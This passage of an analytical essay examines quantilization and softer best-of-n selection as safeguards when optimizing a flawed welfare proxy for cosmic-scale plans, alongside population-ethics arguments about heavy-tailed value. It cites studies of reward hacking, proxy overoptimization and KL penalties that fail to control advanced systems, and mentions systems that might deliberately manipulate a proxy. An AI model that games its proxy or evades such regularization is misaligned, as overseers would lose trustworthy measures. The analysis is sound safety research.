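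A safety filter did not solve the problem. In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. The number of unsafe decisions still rose, from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A larger search finds more actions whose danger the verifier cannot detect, and no rule based only on the verifier's predictions can remove them.

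### Softer forms of best-of-*n*

Soft best-of-*n* also draws *n* samples, then picks one at random with probability proportional to *e*^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every sample has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which takes the highest-scoring answer from a random number of samples. Their formula implies that no answer becomes more than *m* times as likely as under the base model, where *m* is the average number of samples.

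In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy accurate for most of 60,000 answers but reversed its relation to true value at the top. Even when this affected only the top 5 percent, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-*n* from around 50 samples onward. They also trained reward models on imperfect preference data. When a reward model consistently disagreed with the true standard, the best choice was not to select at all.

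Soft selection also helped Khattar and colleagues' robots. With 75 candidates, the best setting raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the verifier's arm was not responsive enough, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it was too responsive. With noisy positions, the gain was only about one percentage point. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit, and no single setting was best for both safety and completion under every kind of error.

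Another approach, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), penalizes unfamiliar answers by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score. On a set of school mathematics problems, as the number of samples grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* rose and then fell, while accuracy with the penalty kept improving. Unlike a quantilizer, this method uses a guess about where the proxy fails. For cosmic plans, such a penalty would tend to rule out designed minds, which are unfamiliar but might be the most valuable use of the resources.

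### What carries over to welfare at cosmic scale

The cap on probability carries over because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on what the choosers select. The experiments also support moderate selection over either extreme, at least when the proxy is informative about ordinary cases.

Finding the right amount is much harder without a true score. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing λ or *n* needs a sample of true scores, and Khattar and colleagues could identify their best settings only by checking what the robots did. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking that lists quantilization among existing remedies, makes a similar point about regularization, which penalizes a system for straying from a trusted policy. Overseers who can't detect the hacking will struggle to judge how strong the penalty should be.

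Planners could test a quick welfare proxy against a slower, more careful one, much as Gao and colleagues tested small reward models against a large one. But they warn that their design ignores any gap between the large model's judgments and what people want. Both welfare measures could likewise score a galaxy as full of happy minds when nothing in it feels anything. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models were too weak to do.

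The failures in these experiments were mild, and they happened often enough to count. A robot can try again if it fails to hand over a soda, and the corrupt tile in Everitt and colleagues' grid was worth zero, only slightly less than an empty one. Khattar and colleagues' 600 attempts per setting are enough to measure a violation rate of 5 or 10 percent, but a disaster that happens once in 10,000 attempts would probably not show up.

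The experimenters also had a ready-made base distribution, either recorded games or a trained model's ordinary output, but people planning how to use cosmic resources would have to construct one.

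## What distribution could plans for the cosmos be drawn from?

A quantilizer can only choose plans that its base distribution γ contains, and its safety guarantee depends on how safe γ is. In Taylor's setting, γ can be the distribution of actions a human would take. This is a sensible choice because people rarely take dangerous actions themselves, even though they often forget to penalize those actions in a proxy.

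Plans for the cosmos can't be drawn from a record of human behavior, because nobody has ever allocated resources on that scale. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions could come from but leaves it open. MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution, γ. Specifying it is probably the hardest step in applying quantilization to cosmic resources.

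### Why rare failures are not enough

Planners need a distribution γ in which few plans have large hidden harms and some plans are excellent, and they need someone who can vouch for both properties.

Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution γ has probability *g* of being excellent and probability ε of being a failure. A quantilizer can raise either probability by at most a factor of 1/*q*, so planners who want at least an even chance of an excellent plan can't set *q* higher than 2*g*. The upper bound on the chance of failure, ε/*q*, is then at least ε/(2*g*).

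If one plan in 10,000 is excellent and one in a million is a failure, *q* can be 0.0002, and the chance of failure is at most 0.5 percent. If the two numbers are swapped, ε/*q* is 50, which puts no limit on the chance of failure. Failures therefore have to be much rarer than excellent plans under γ.

### Extending societies that people know

The most cautious candidate for γ starts with human lives and communities that go well, and varies their size, culture, laws and technology. People living in these communities can confirm that their lives are good, and ordinary measures of welfare work fairly well there.

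Even a familiar way of life could have new hidden harms when a civilization copies it across galaxies, because it would have to last far longer than any society has. Suppose a good society has a one in a million chance per century of turning into a permanent tyranny. Over 5,000 years of history, the chance of this happening to a given society is only about one in 20,000. Over a billion years, it would happen to nearly every settlement.

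Flaws would also spread with settlement. Settlers who brought Earth's ecosystems with them would bring the suffering of wild animals too, which a proxy that counts only people would leave out. A proxy that adds up lives might also overvalue repetition. It would score 20 billion identical galaxies 20 billion times as high as one, but if an exact copy of a life adds no value, all of them together are worth only as much as a single galaxy.

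People are imperfect judges even of their own societies. Many slave owners thought that theirs went well.

Planners could generate plans by making small random changes to a society they trust. They would need a measure of distance under which nearby societies are nearly always safe. Comparing the texts of constitutions wouldn't work, because changing one word could strip a group of its rights. Comparing effects on people's lives would be better, but a change with no visible effect at first could still make a terrible one more likely later. Planners could also give more probability to plans that alter the universe less, but the most probable plan would then be to leave the galaxies alone.

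This candidate also excludes some of the best possibilities. By Bostrom's estimates, the reachable stars could sustain 10²³ times as many digital human minds as biological humans. If digital minds can feel, and value grows in proportion to the number of lives, a γ that contains only biological humans leaves out nearly all of the possible value.

### Asking people what they would do

Planners could instead ask many people to reflect at length on how they would spend the resources, and use their proposals as γ. This would allow new ideas but exclude plans that no human would suggest.

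If the planners wanted more proposals than they could collect, they might train a model to predict them. A model that predicted a person's proposal almost exactly would put nearly all the probability on one plan, and the top 1 percent of γ would be that same plan. The designers could restore some variety by changing the person's circumstances, such as the order of the options, the temperature of the room or a few random words the person has just thought of. But it isn't obvious why anyone should trust a plan for a billion galaxies that a person would propose only under some of these circumstances.

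A less accurate model is more dangerous. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that pursue a reward under a penalty for straying from a trusted policy, measured by KL divergence. They show that if the trusted policy is replaced by a Bayesian model that predicts it, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system. Systems at the time were too weak to show this exact failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the theory is relevant in practice.

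A quantilizer caps the probability of every plan, which is stricter than a limit on KL divergence, so the result may not carry over directly. But the cap is relative to the model's predictions, and in unfamiliar situations a model has to spread its predictions over many possibilities, including things people would never do. Suppose people would propose a particular disastrous plan one time in a billion, and the model puts the chance at one in 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then pick that plan 10 percent of the time. With the true probabilities, it would pick the plan at most once in 10 million draws.

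Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the principle in their title, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Read literally, the new principle would allow very few plans for distant galaxies, because there is hardly anything that people would certainly be willing to do with them.

Human proposals may also lack the best plans. The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI system that can solve a Sudoku puzzle, but not the way a human does. If it learns to imitate how a human fills in the squares, it usually makes mistakes, so a quantilizer that draws from these imitations will probably not find the solution. Suppose the imitation gets each of 50 blank squares right half the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole puzzle about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 solves it at most about once in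 10¹³. An excellent cosmic plan might similarly need many details to be right at once.

The planners could avoid this problem by asking people which plans they would endorse. A search program could then find plans that nobody would have thought of, and people would only have to judge them. But a strong search may find plans that merely look good to the judges. *Embedded Agency* argues that nobody could trust human judgment under such conditions, or the judgment of an AI system whose values perfectly matched a human's.

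A random draw doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a chess program makes only moves that people recognize as good. Computers play so much better than people that people would approve of many of the moves both rate highly for the wrong reasons. In chess, these moves still turn out well, because the program is trying to win, which is what people want. Plans that score well on a faulty welfare proxy could gain approval in the same way and turn out badly. It is therefore safer to draw from plans that people would propose unaided, even though they include fewer excellent ones.

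### Mixing moral theories

Planners who are unsure which moral theory is right could base γ on several. They would pick a theory at random, with probability equal to their confidence in it, then draw a plan from those it recommends. Excellent plans would be common under this γ if any of the theories were right.

But failures might be just as common. Suppose the planners put 50 percent on hedonism, 30 percent on satisfied preferences and 20 percent on a list of goods, and that each theory's favorite plans are worthless on the other two. The chance of failure under γ is then 50, 70 or 80 percent, depending on which theory is right, so no *q* of 0.5 or less gives any guarantee against failure.

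Ranking the plans by a proxy can also cancel the effect of the mixture. If the proxy measures pleasure, the hedonist plans rank highest. Since they make up half of γ, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 or less draws only from them, as if the planners had trusted hedonism from the start.

Combining the theories in the proxy would help more. Suppose two theories have equal weight. Plan A scores 100 on one and 0 on the other, and plan B scores 45 on both. Averaging the scores favors plan A, by 50 to 45, but multiplying them favors plan B, because plan A's product is zero.

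Multiplying lets any theory rule out a plan, even an eccentric theory that the planners barely believe. It also requires the theories to share a meaningful zero point. Philosophers might be able to vouch for particular theories, but nobody could be sure the list of theories was complete.

### Including everything that is physically possible

The widest base distribution γ gives some probability to every possible arrangement of the available matter. It excludes no good plan, so nobody has to show that it is broad enough, but nearly all of these arrangements are lifeless.

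A household robot that is meant to make coffee has the same difficulty on a small scale. If the base distribution is random motor commands, the robot will almost always lie on the floor and twitch, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small *q* to get any coffee. Suppose the base distribution instead comes from people operating the robot with a joystick, who make coffee in half of their attempts. A quantilizer that draws from the best quarter of those attempts will always make coffee.

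A quantilizer is arguably equivalent to a maximizer limited to about log₂(1/*q*) bits of choice. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ plans.

1. **A limited maximizer can do about as well as a quantilizer.** Write a long list of random draws from γ. On average, one draw in every 1/*q* is in the top fraction *q*, so a plan from the top slice will almost certainly appear within a few times 1/*q* entries. Stating its position takes only a few bits more than log₂(1/*q*), so a maximizer that can choose only that many bits can point to it.
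2. **A quantilizer can do about as well as a limited maximizer.** Suppose γ gives any plan with an *n*-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best of these plans is then probable enough to fill a slice of that size by itself. A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ therefore picks either that plan or one with at least as high a score.

The first half works for any distribution γ, while the second needs one that favors plans with short descriptions. In the coffee example, *q* = 0.25 corresponds to 2 bits, which is enough to choose among four recordings. The best of four random recordings makes coffee 94 percent of the time.

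A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 applies about 6.6 bits of selection. If the plan the planners want has a base probability of one in a trillion, picking it out takes about 40 bits, and this quantilizer would pick it with a probability of at most one in 10 billion. To be sure of getting it, the planners would have to lower *q* to one in a trillion, which allows the expected hidden cost to be up to a trillion times as high as under γ.

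Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary computer text, at 8 bits per character. If a plan takes 1,000 bits to describe and every description of that length is equally likely, the plan's probability is about one in 10³⁰¹.

Failures are also extremely rare when γ includes everything, because a lifeless galaxy correctly gets a low score. The safety of quantilization depends on whether fakes outnumber genuine successes among the high-scoring plans. If each extra bit of description halves a plan's probability, and minds that only look happy take 100 fewer bits to describe than minds that are happy, the fakes are about 10³⁰ times as common. Nearly every high-scoring plan would then be a fake, and no choice of *q* could help.

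Quantilization's protection comes mostly from γ, the distribution that plans are drawn from. The number of bits measures only how hard the planners select. Choosing among four recordings of people making coffee is nearly harmless, but choosing among four unknown programs may not be, even though both choices take two bits. Some critics therefore go too far when they conclude from the argument about bits that quantilization is just the old idea of restricting an AI system's output under another name.

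### How quantilizing can fail with a reasonable distribution

Planners could miss good plans even if γ contains them. Suppose 89.9 percent of plans are ordinary, with a score and a true value of 50. Another 10 percent are improved, with a score of 80 and a true value of 78. The last 0.1 percent have a score of 100 but a true value of 0.

With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer mostly draws improved plans, and the average true value is about 77. With *q* = 0.5, it draws too many ordinary plans, and the average is about 56. With *q* = 0.001, it draws only worthless plans. The scores alone don't show which *q* is right.

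Without the improved plans, no amount of selection would help, because a plan could score high only by causing a lot of hidden harm. The problem would be the proxy, and the planners would do best to ignore it.

Instead of accepting a fixed fraction of plans, the planners could accept every plan that scores within some percentage of the maximum. They would then be less likely to accept mediocre plans, but more likely to accept only dangerous ones. In the example, accepting plans within 25 percent of the top score gives an average of about 77, while accepting those within 10 percent gives an average of zero.

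Designers could reduce these risks by making sure that some safe plan gets a high score. For example, they could ask an AI system for one paperclip, give no extra credit for more, and supply some steel and simple machinery to melt and stretch it. People can see that the system could get full marks safely this way. Many small variations on this plan are probably safe too, so a good share of the high-scoring plans would be harmless.

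A cosmic version might cap the welfare score at a level that well-understood human settlements could reach. Stranger plans would then earn no extra reward, although the cap wouldn't exclude them. The planners would still have to predict correctly that the settlements would turn out well, which is much harder than predicting how to make a paperclip.

### Can anyone know how common failures are?

Planners would have to derive ε for cosmic plans mostly from argument. A civilization could try out plans on one planet, but a thousand-year trial would miss any flaw that takes longer or needs more space to appear. In principle, planners could calculate ε from a probability distribution over everything that might go wrong, but *Embedded Agency* points out that this works only if the distribution reflects the possible risks well enough. Planners can hardly give the right probability to a kind of failure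 that nobody has thought of.

Their arguments might also rest on a false assumption. Suppose every plan in γ relies on the same kind of computer, and the planners think there is a 1 percent chance that such computers can't feel anything. Then ε is at least 1 percent, and for *q* = 0.01 the usual limit of ε/*q* is useless because it is at least 1.

In this case, however, the limit is too pessimistic. If the computers feel nothing, all the plans fail, and selecting among them can't make that any more likely. Let *s* be the chance of a failure that affects every plan, and let ε′ be the chance that a plan drawn from γ fails if there is no shared failure. The quantilizer's chance of failure is then at most

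*s* + ε′/*q*.

With *s* = 0.01, ε′ = 0.000001 and *q* = 0.01, this is about 1.01 percent. So planners can benefit from quantilizing without being 99.99 percent sure of their basic assumptions, but they can't reduce the shared risk by choosing a larger *q*. Adding plans that don't rely on these computers would help only if the quantilizer sometimes picked one of those plans.

If the planners can't put a reasonable limit on hidden costs, they can decline to choose. A planner who wants the best guarantee should act only if that guarantee is better than leaving the resources unused. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best guarantee is 1 − √(2*k*), where *k* is the average hidden cost under γ. This is positive only if *k* is below 0.5. Ord's figures suggest that the planners would lose little by waiting to learn more.

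### A cautious distribution or a wide one?

A cautious γ has fewer unknown failures but may exclude the best futures, while a wide γ includes those futures along with an unknown number of failures that score equally well. Arbital's *Mild optimization* raises the problem of missing the best futures for quantilizers in general. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer seems likely to fall short of them, because it avoids narrowing down the future too far even when that would lead somewhere extremely good. The loss could be large if nearly ideal futures are as rare as some people think.

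Planners could try to escape the dilemma by widening γ in steps. They would begin with plans they trust, see how those turn out, and gradually add new kinds of plans, falling back on the original ones whenever they were unsure. The risks would add up, so with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step, 1,000 steps would carry a risk of about 9.5 percent. If each step were at most half as risky as the one before, the total risk would stay below twice that of the first step, however many steps they took. But the planners would have to estimate each risk from what they had learned so far, and a single bad estimate could lead to disaster.

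The strongest reply to the dilemma is that people may want only a modest improvement on a baseline they trust. They can do much better than a typical plan without finding the best one. Suppose true value under γ follows a bell curve and the proxy is accurate. The best 1 percent of plans then average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best trillionth average about 7.2. Moving from the best 1 percent to the best trillionth multiplies the possible hidden harm by 10 billion but less than triples the gain.

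Planners could also give extra protection to what they already have. According to MIRI, Taylor describes a version of quantilization that keeps impact low in one chosen domain without requiring low impact overall. A civilization could choose the Milky Way as that domain and accept more risk elsewhere.

The strength of this reply depends on what the planners value. If they hold a bounded view of value, settlements somewhat better than the best human societies might achieve nearly everything worth having, but on a linear view a modest gain over biological human societies could still leave almost all the potential value of the galaxies unrealized.

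## How much value is lost if the proxy is accurate?

If every plan's score equals its true value, a maximizer picks the best plan, and a milder rule can at most match it. The quantilizer's loss is then the value of the best plan minus the average value of the top fraction *q*. This loss depends mainly on how value is spread among the plans in the base distribution γ.

### The loss under three distributions

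Suppose *q* is 0.01. Some distributions have no highest value, so let the best plan be the best of a billion random draws from γ, and let an empty universe be worth zero. Nobody has measured how the value of cosmic plans is distributed, so the figures below are only an illustration.

| How value is spread under γ | Best of a billion draws | Average of the top 1% | Share of the best kept |
|---|---|---|---|
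| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 99.5% |
| Bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 | 16.1 | 12.7 | 79% |
| Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 2 | 56,000 | 20 | 0.04% |

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail. With a tail index of 2, the chance that a plan is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², so the top 1 percent of plans starts at 10. Plans above any threshold average twice that threshold, so the top 1 percent averages 20. The best of *n* draws averages about √(π*n*), which is 56,000 for a billion draws.

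How much a smaller *q* helps depends on the distribution. With the bell curve, cutting *q* from 0.01 to one in a million raises the average from 12.7 to about 14.9, which is 93 percent of the best. With the Pareto distribution, the average rises a hundredfold, to 2,000, but that is still less than 4 percent of the best. To average half of the best, the planners would need a *q* of about 5 in a billion, which would put almost no limit on the chance of failure unless failures were far rarer than 5 in a billion.

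The share of value kept also depends heavily on the tail index. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps about 4 percent of the best value when the index is 5 and about 21 percent when it is 10.

The 79 percent for the bell curve depends on where zero is. The quantilizer falls short of the best plan by about 3.4 standard deviations wherever the curve is centered. That would be a loss of 3 percent if the average plan were worth 100 instead of 10, and 56 percent if it were worth nothing.

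A satisficer might instead accept any plan worth at least half as much as the best. If it draws at random from the plans that pass, the results are as follows:

| How value is spread under γ | Threshold | Plans that pass | Average value of those plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Bell curve | 8.0 | 97% | 10.1 |
| Pareto | 28,000 | About one in a billion | 56,000 |

On the bell curve, this satisficer hardly selects at all and gets 63 percent of the best value. With the Pareto distribution, it does as well on average as taking the best of a billion draws, but it can make a plan almost 800 million times as likely as it was under γ. Satisficing is then nearly the same as maximizing, and nearly as risky if the proxy is wrong.

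### Most futures may fall far short of the best

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future mostly great if it has at least half that value. They measure value by comparing futures to gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best one and extinction.

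"Mostly great" is a demanding standard for a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely in the solar system, with nature restored and hardly any suffering. If this utopia is not mostly great, then a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction would be better than getting the utopia for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that the utopia would probably not be mostly great.

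A single flaw can ruin a future without anyone noticing. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, which often did not seem wrong at the time. A future society could treat digital minds as property. Or it could give them full voting rights and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human control, if anything is. Even leaving the galaxies alone would be risky, because some environmentalists would see them as a nature preserve, but on other views this would be an enormous waste.

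In an illustrative model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

Great futures are rare in the model but not hard for a quantilizer to find. By the same formula, the top 1 percent of futures average about 0.36, which is 38 percent of the best of a billion draws. A satisficer with a threshold of half the best value would accept about one plan in 1,000. These losses are serious but much smaller than those with the Pareto distribution, because no product of these factors can exceed 1. With ten factors instead of five, the quantilizer would keep only about 5 percent.

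The factors might also be correlated, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make fewer mistakes about welfare. If all five factors were always equal, the top 1 percent of futures would average about 0.98. Planners could therefore lose much less value by using a γ made up of coherent plans from careful people rather than random combinations of features.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, fewer than about 1 percent of futures would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They don't discuss quantilizers, but if γ resembled that distribution of futures, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and an accurate proxy would be certain to pick a mostly great future only on views that are not fussy. A γ made up of plans by people trying to do good might contain a larger share of mostly great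 futures.

### Why the tail may be heavy on a linear view

On a linear view, a future has to use most of the reachable resources to be mostly great. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A mostly great future would also have to use those resources in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses probably produce far more value per unit of resource than almost any others.

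Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and citations per scientific paper all have heavy tails. Experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky described moments during his epileptic episodes for which one might give up ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating, but note that both had ordinary human brains, and other kinds of minds might be capable of much more.

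In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity followed a Pareto distribution, the chance that the highest value is at least double the second highest would be 2 to the power of minus the tail index. A chance of one half would therefore imply an index of 1, which means a heavier tail than in the earlier example and an infinite average intensity.

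This pattern can't continue indefinitely in minds with finite resources. People may also be poor at comparing the intensity of remembered experiences. The survey covers only intensity, whereas the loss depends on how much welfare whole plans produce, which also depends on the resources each experience takes. The evidence makes a heavy tail plausible but doesn't show how far it extends.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even someone who is unsure whether the tail is heavy should expect a heavy tail on average. If there is a 90 percent chance that value follows the bell curve in the first table and a 10 percent chance that it follows the Pareto distribution, the best plan is worth about 5,600 on average and the top 1 percent about 13.4. The quantilizer therefore keeps only 0.24 percent of the best plan's expected value, although it has a 90 percent chance of keeping 79 percent of the actual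 value.

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) considers whether resources might have diminishing returns even for a classical utilitarian. A civilization might use them to look for a way to create infinite value. It would try the most promising ideas first, so each further galaxy would add less to its chance of success. Or it might cooperate with distant civilizations that it could never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. It would start with the most valuable partners, so returns would diminish here too. MacAskill replies that the target would still be narrow, because the future would have to be optimized for something very specific and unusual.

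### Would the most intense experiences be worth their cost?

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that spread through the universe and turn planets into hedonium. If each increase in the quality of an experience takes more resources than the one before, the robots would produce more welfare by creating many mediocre experiences than by fully optimizing every planet.

A simple formula for resource use, which is not Trammell's, shows why. Suppose it takes 1 unit of resources to run a mind at all and another *x*² units to give it an experience of intensity *x*. The welfare per unit of resources is then *x*/(1 + *x*²).

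| Intensity | Resources per mind | Welfare per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.10 |

Welfare is highest at an intensity of 1, and a plan with half or twice that intensity still achieves 80 percent of the maximum. In this model, a quantilizer would lose little welfare, because the best plans are only slightly better than many ordinary ones.

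The result would reverse if each increase in intensity took fewer resources than the last. If an experience of intensity *x* took only √*x* extra units of resources, the welfare per unit would be 0.5 at an intensity of 1 and 99 at an intensity of 10,000. People often need more resources for each further increase in pleasure, since a second holiday rarely gives as much pleasure as the first, but this might not be true of minds designed to feel pleasure.

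Trammell's argument also weakens over a finite period, because spreading through space then has diminishing returns and the robots would generally optimize each planet more fully. The edge of the affectable universe would have a similar effect, since a civilization that had settled every galaxy it could reach could not spread further. In the model above, moderate intensities would remain the best use of energy if it were still scarce. But if the civilization had plenty of energy and no more room for new minds, it would do better to make existing minds' experiences more intense.

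Even if Trammell is right about costs, his argument removes only one possible source of a heavy tail. Two plans designed to produce equally intense experiences could still differ enormously in value if, for example, one used hardware that felt nothing.

### What happens if value has a ceiling?

On a bounded view, a quantilizer may lose very little even if the amount of welfare has a heavy tail. Suppose a plan that produces an amount of welfare *w* has value *w*/(*w* + *K*). This value approaches a ceiling of 1 as *w* grows, and is half the ceiling when *w* equals *K*. If *w* follows the Pareto distribution above and *K* is 1, the top 1 percent of plans average about 94 percent of the best plan's value.

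The loss depends heavily on how high the ceiling *K* is. If *K* is 1,000, the quantilizer keeps only about 2 percent of the value. At that ceiling, most plans produce so little welfare compared with *K* that value is nearly proportional to welfare, as on a linear view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views have a ceiling low enough to matter. The most natural kind limits the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity could change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, the value curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

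A view could instead limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. Suppose the common-sense utopia, which takes up a single solar system, already reaches half of that limit. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

A measure of value could add up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each total. Suppose it treats them symmetrically, so that one star system of misery, like one of happiness, gets halfway to its limit. A civilization that used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things would fill about one star system with misery, and its future would lose half its value no matter how good everything else was. The best plans would therefore involve essentially no suffering. An accurate proxy would rank these plans first, but a quantilizer would be sure to pick one only if they made up at least a fraction *q* of the base distribution γ.

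Alternatively, the view could subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A future could then contain a great deal of suffering and still be mostly great, so a mostly great future would be easy to reach. But a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of flourishing would cancel out and be no better than extinction, while adding one utopia around a single star would make the total mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They also object that such views may favor extinction if value has no lower limit, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

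Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. That conclusion depends partly on counting linear views as plausible, although they acknowledge that these views can seem fanatical. On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

### How should planners combine these views?

Planners who are unsure which view is right might average the loss across the views, weighting each by how likely they think it is. To do this, they would have to compare amounts of value between theories.

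Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, so its average value is about 0.53. But using the same scale for every view assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all of them, and nothing in the views requires that.

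Oddly, the assumption implies that learning the universe is larger should reduce the weight an unbounded view gets in ordinary decisions. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better, so the value of any fixed improvement, such as saving one life, would have shrunk to less than a billionth of its former share of that total. Someone who used this method would therefore have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary decisions.

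Other methods are to give every view the same spread of value across possible outcomes (variance normalization), or to compare views in pairs by finding outcomes on which they seem to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the various methods to a choice between two options:

| Option | Nearly ideal future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
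| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Setting the best future at 1 on every view strongly favors the cautious option. Variance normalization favors it only slightly, and the pairwise method strongly favors the ambitious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the last two methods more plausible. Under both, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is greater for the unbounded view than for the bounded ones. But they call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't draw strong conclusions.

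The same problem makes it hard to give a single figure for the quantilizer's loss. Suppose the planners put equal weight on a linear view, on which the quantilizer keeps 0.04 percent of the best plan's value, and a bounded view, on which it keeps 94 percent. If the best plan matters equally on both views, the quantilizer keeps 47 percent overall. If the best plan matters 1,000 times as much on the linear view, the quantilizer keeps about 0.13 percent.

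The people who control these resources may be less divided. If they got the resources through the kind of trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe elsewhere, they would mostly be total utilitarians and would judge the loss by a linear standard.

### Are copies of the best life worth as much as the original?

A linear view that adds up welfare favors filling the universe with copies of whichever life or experience has the most welfare per unit of resources. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, sets out a theory on which this would be a mistake. MacAskill developed the idea with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

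The draft compares a world of many different excellent lives with a world of equal size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the varied world. Many people would prefer the varied world, but two standard principles imply that the uniform one is better:

1. Raise everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person. By the Pareto principle, this is an improvement, because some people are better off and nobody is worse off.
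2. The new world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as the uniform one. By the principle of anonymity, the two are equally good.

The Saturation View restricts both principles to worlds with the same kinds of lives or experiences. It places all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar ones close together. Each experience adds its welfare to its own location and to others nearby. As welfare builds up at a location, each further unit adds less value, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total across the map, minus suffering counted in the same way.

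A toy version in the draft uses a three-by-three grid as its map. An experience of a given kind spreads its welfare equally over its own square and all adjacent ones, including diagonals. The exception is the middle square, which is for barely good or barely bad experiences that affect only that square. If the welfare at a square is *x*, the square contributes *x*/(*x* + 1). One kind of experience can reach at most six squares, so a world with only one kind is worth less than 6, however many copies it contains. A world with varied experiences can approach 9.

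Variety also helps when resources are limited. In the toy version, 54 units of welfare are worth at most 5.4 if they come from a single kind of experience, but about 7.6 if they are spread evenly over the eight outer kinds.

In MacAskill's preferred version of the theory, a second copy of a happy life adds almost as much value as the first, and value keeps increasing almost linearly until there is a vast number of copies. The theory therefore gives almost the same results as simple addition in familiar situations, and differs substantially only in cases like a universe of hedonium.

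### How variety could reduce the loss

The draft doesn't discuss quantilization, but under its theory, the loss could be much smaller if planners divided the resources among several random draws. (Whether they should divide them also depends on the risks.) Suppose there are 100 equal shares of resources. The best kind of life produces 1 unit of welfare per share, and a plan from the top 1 percent produces 0.79, as on the bell curve. Let the value of *x* units of welfare from one kind of life be *x*/(1 + *x*/*S*), where *S* is the most that one kind can contribute. For simplicity, assume that every draw is a different kind of life.

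If *S* is 100, copying the best kind of life 100 times gives a value of 50, and drawing 100 different plans gives about 78. If *S* is 1,000, copying gives 91 and drawing gives 79. The two are equal when *S* is about 370. At that point, copying loses about 21 percent of its value to repetition, and drawing loses the same amount because some of the plans drawn are worse.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the maximizer, because its proxy counts only total welfare and so is not accurate by the standard of the Saturation View. With a proxy that counted variety, the maximizer would use the best 100 kinds of life instead of one. If *S* is 100 and the maximizer can choose from a billion kinds, it would get about 95, and the quantilizer would get 83 percent of that.

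The loss shrinks much more when the distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose plans follow the Pareto distribution and each kind of life reaches half its limit at 10 units, where the top 1 percent begins. The 100 random plans then achieve about 61 percent of what the best 100 kinds of life would, because most of the welfare the extreme plans produce is far beyond what their kind of life can usefully add.

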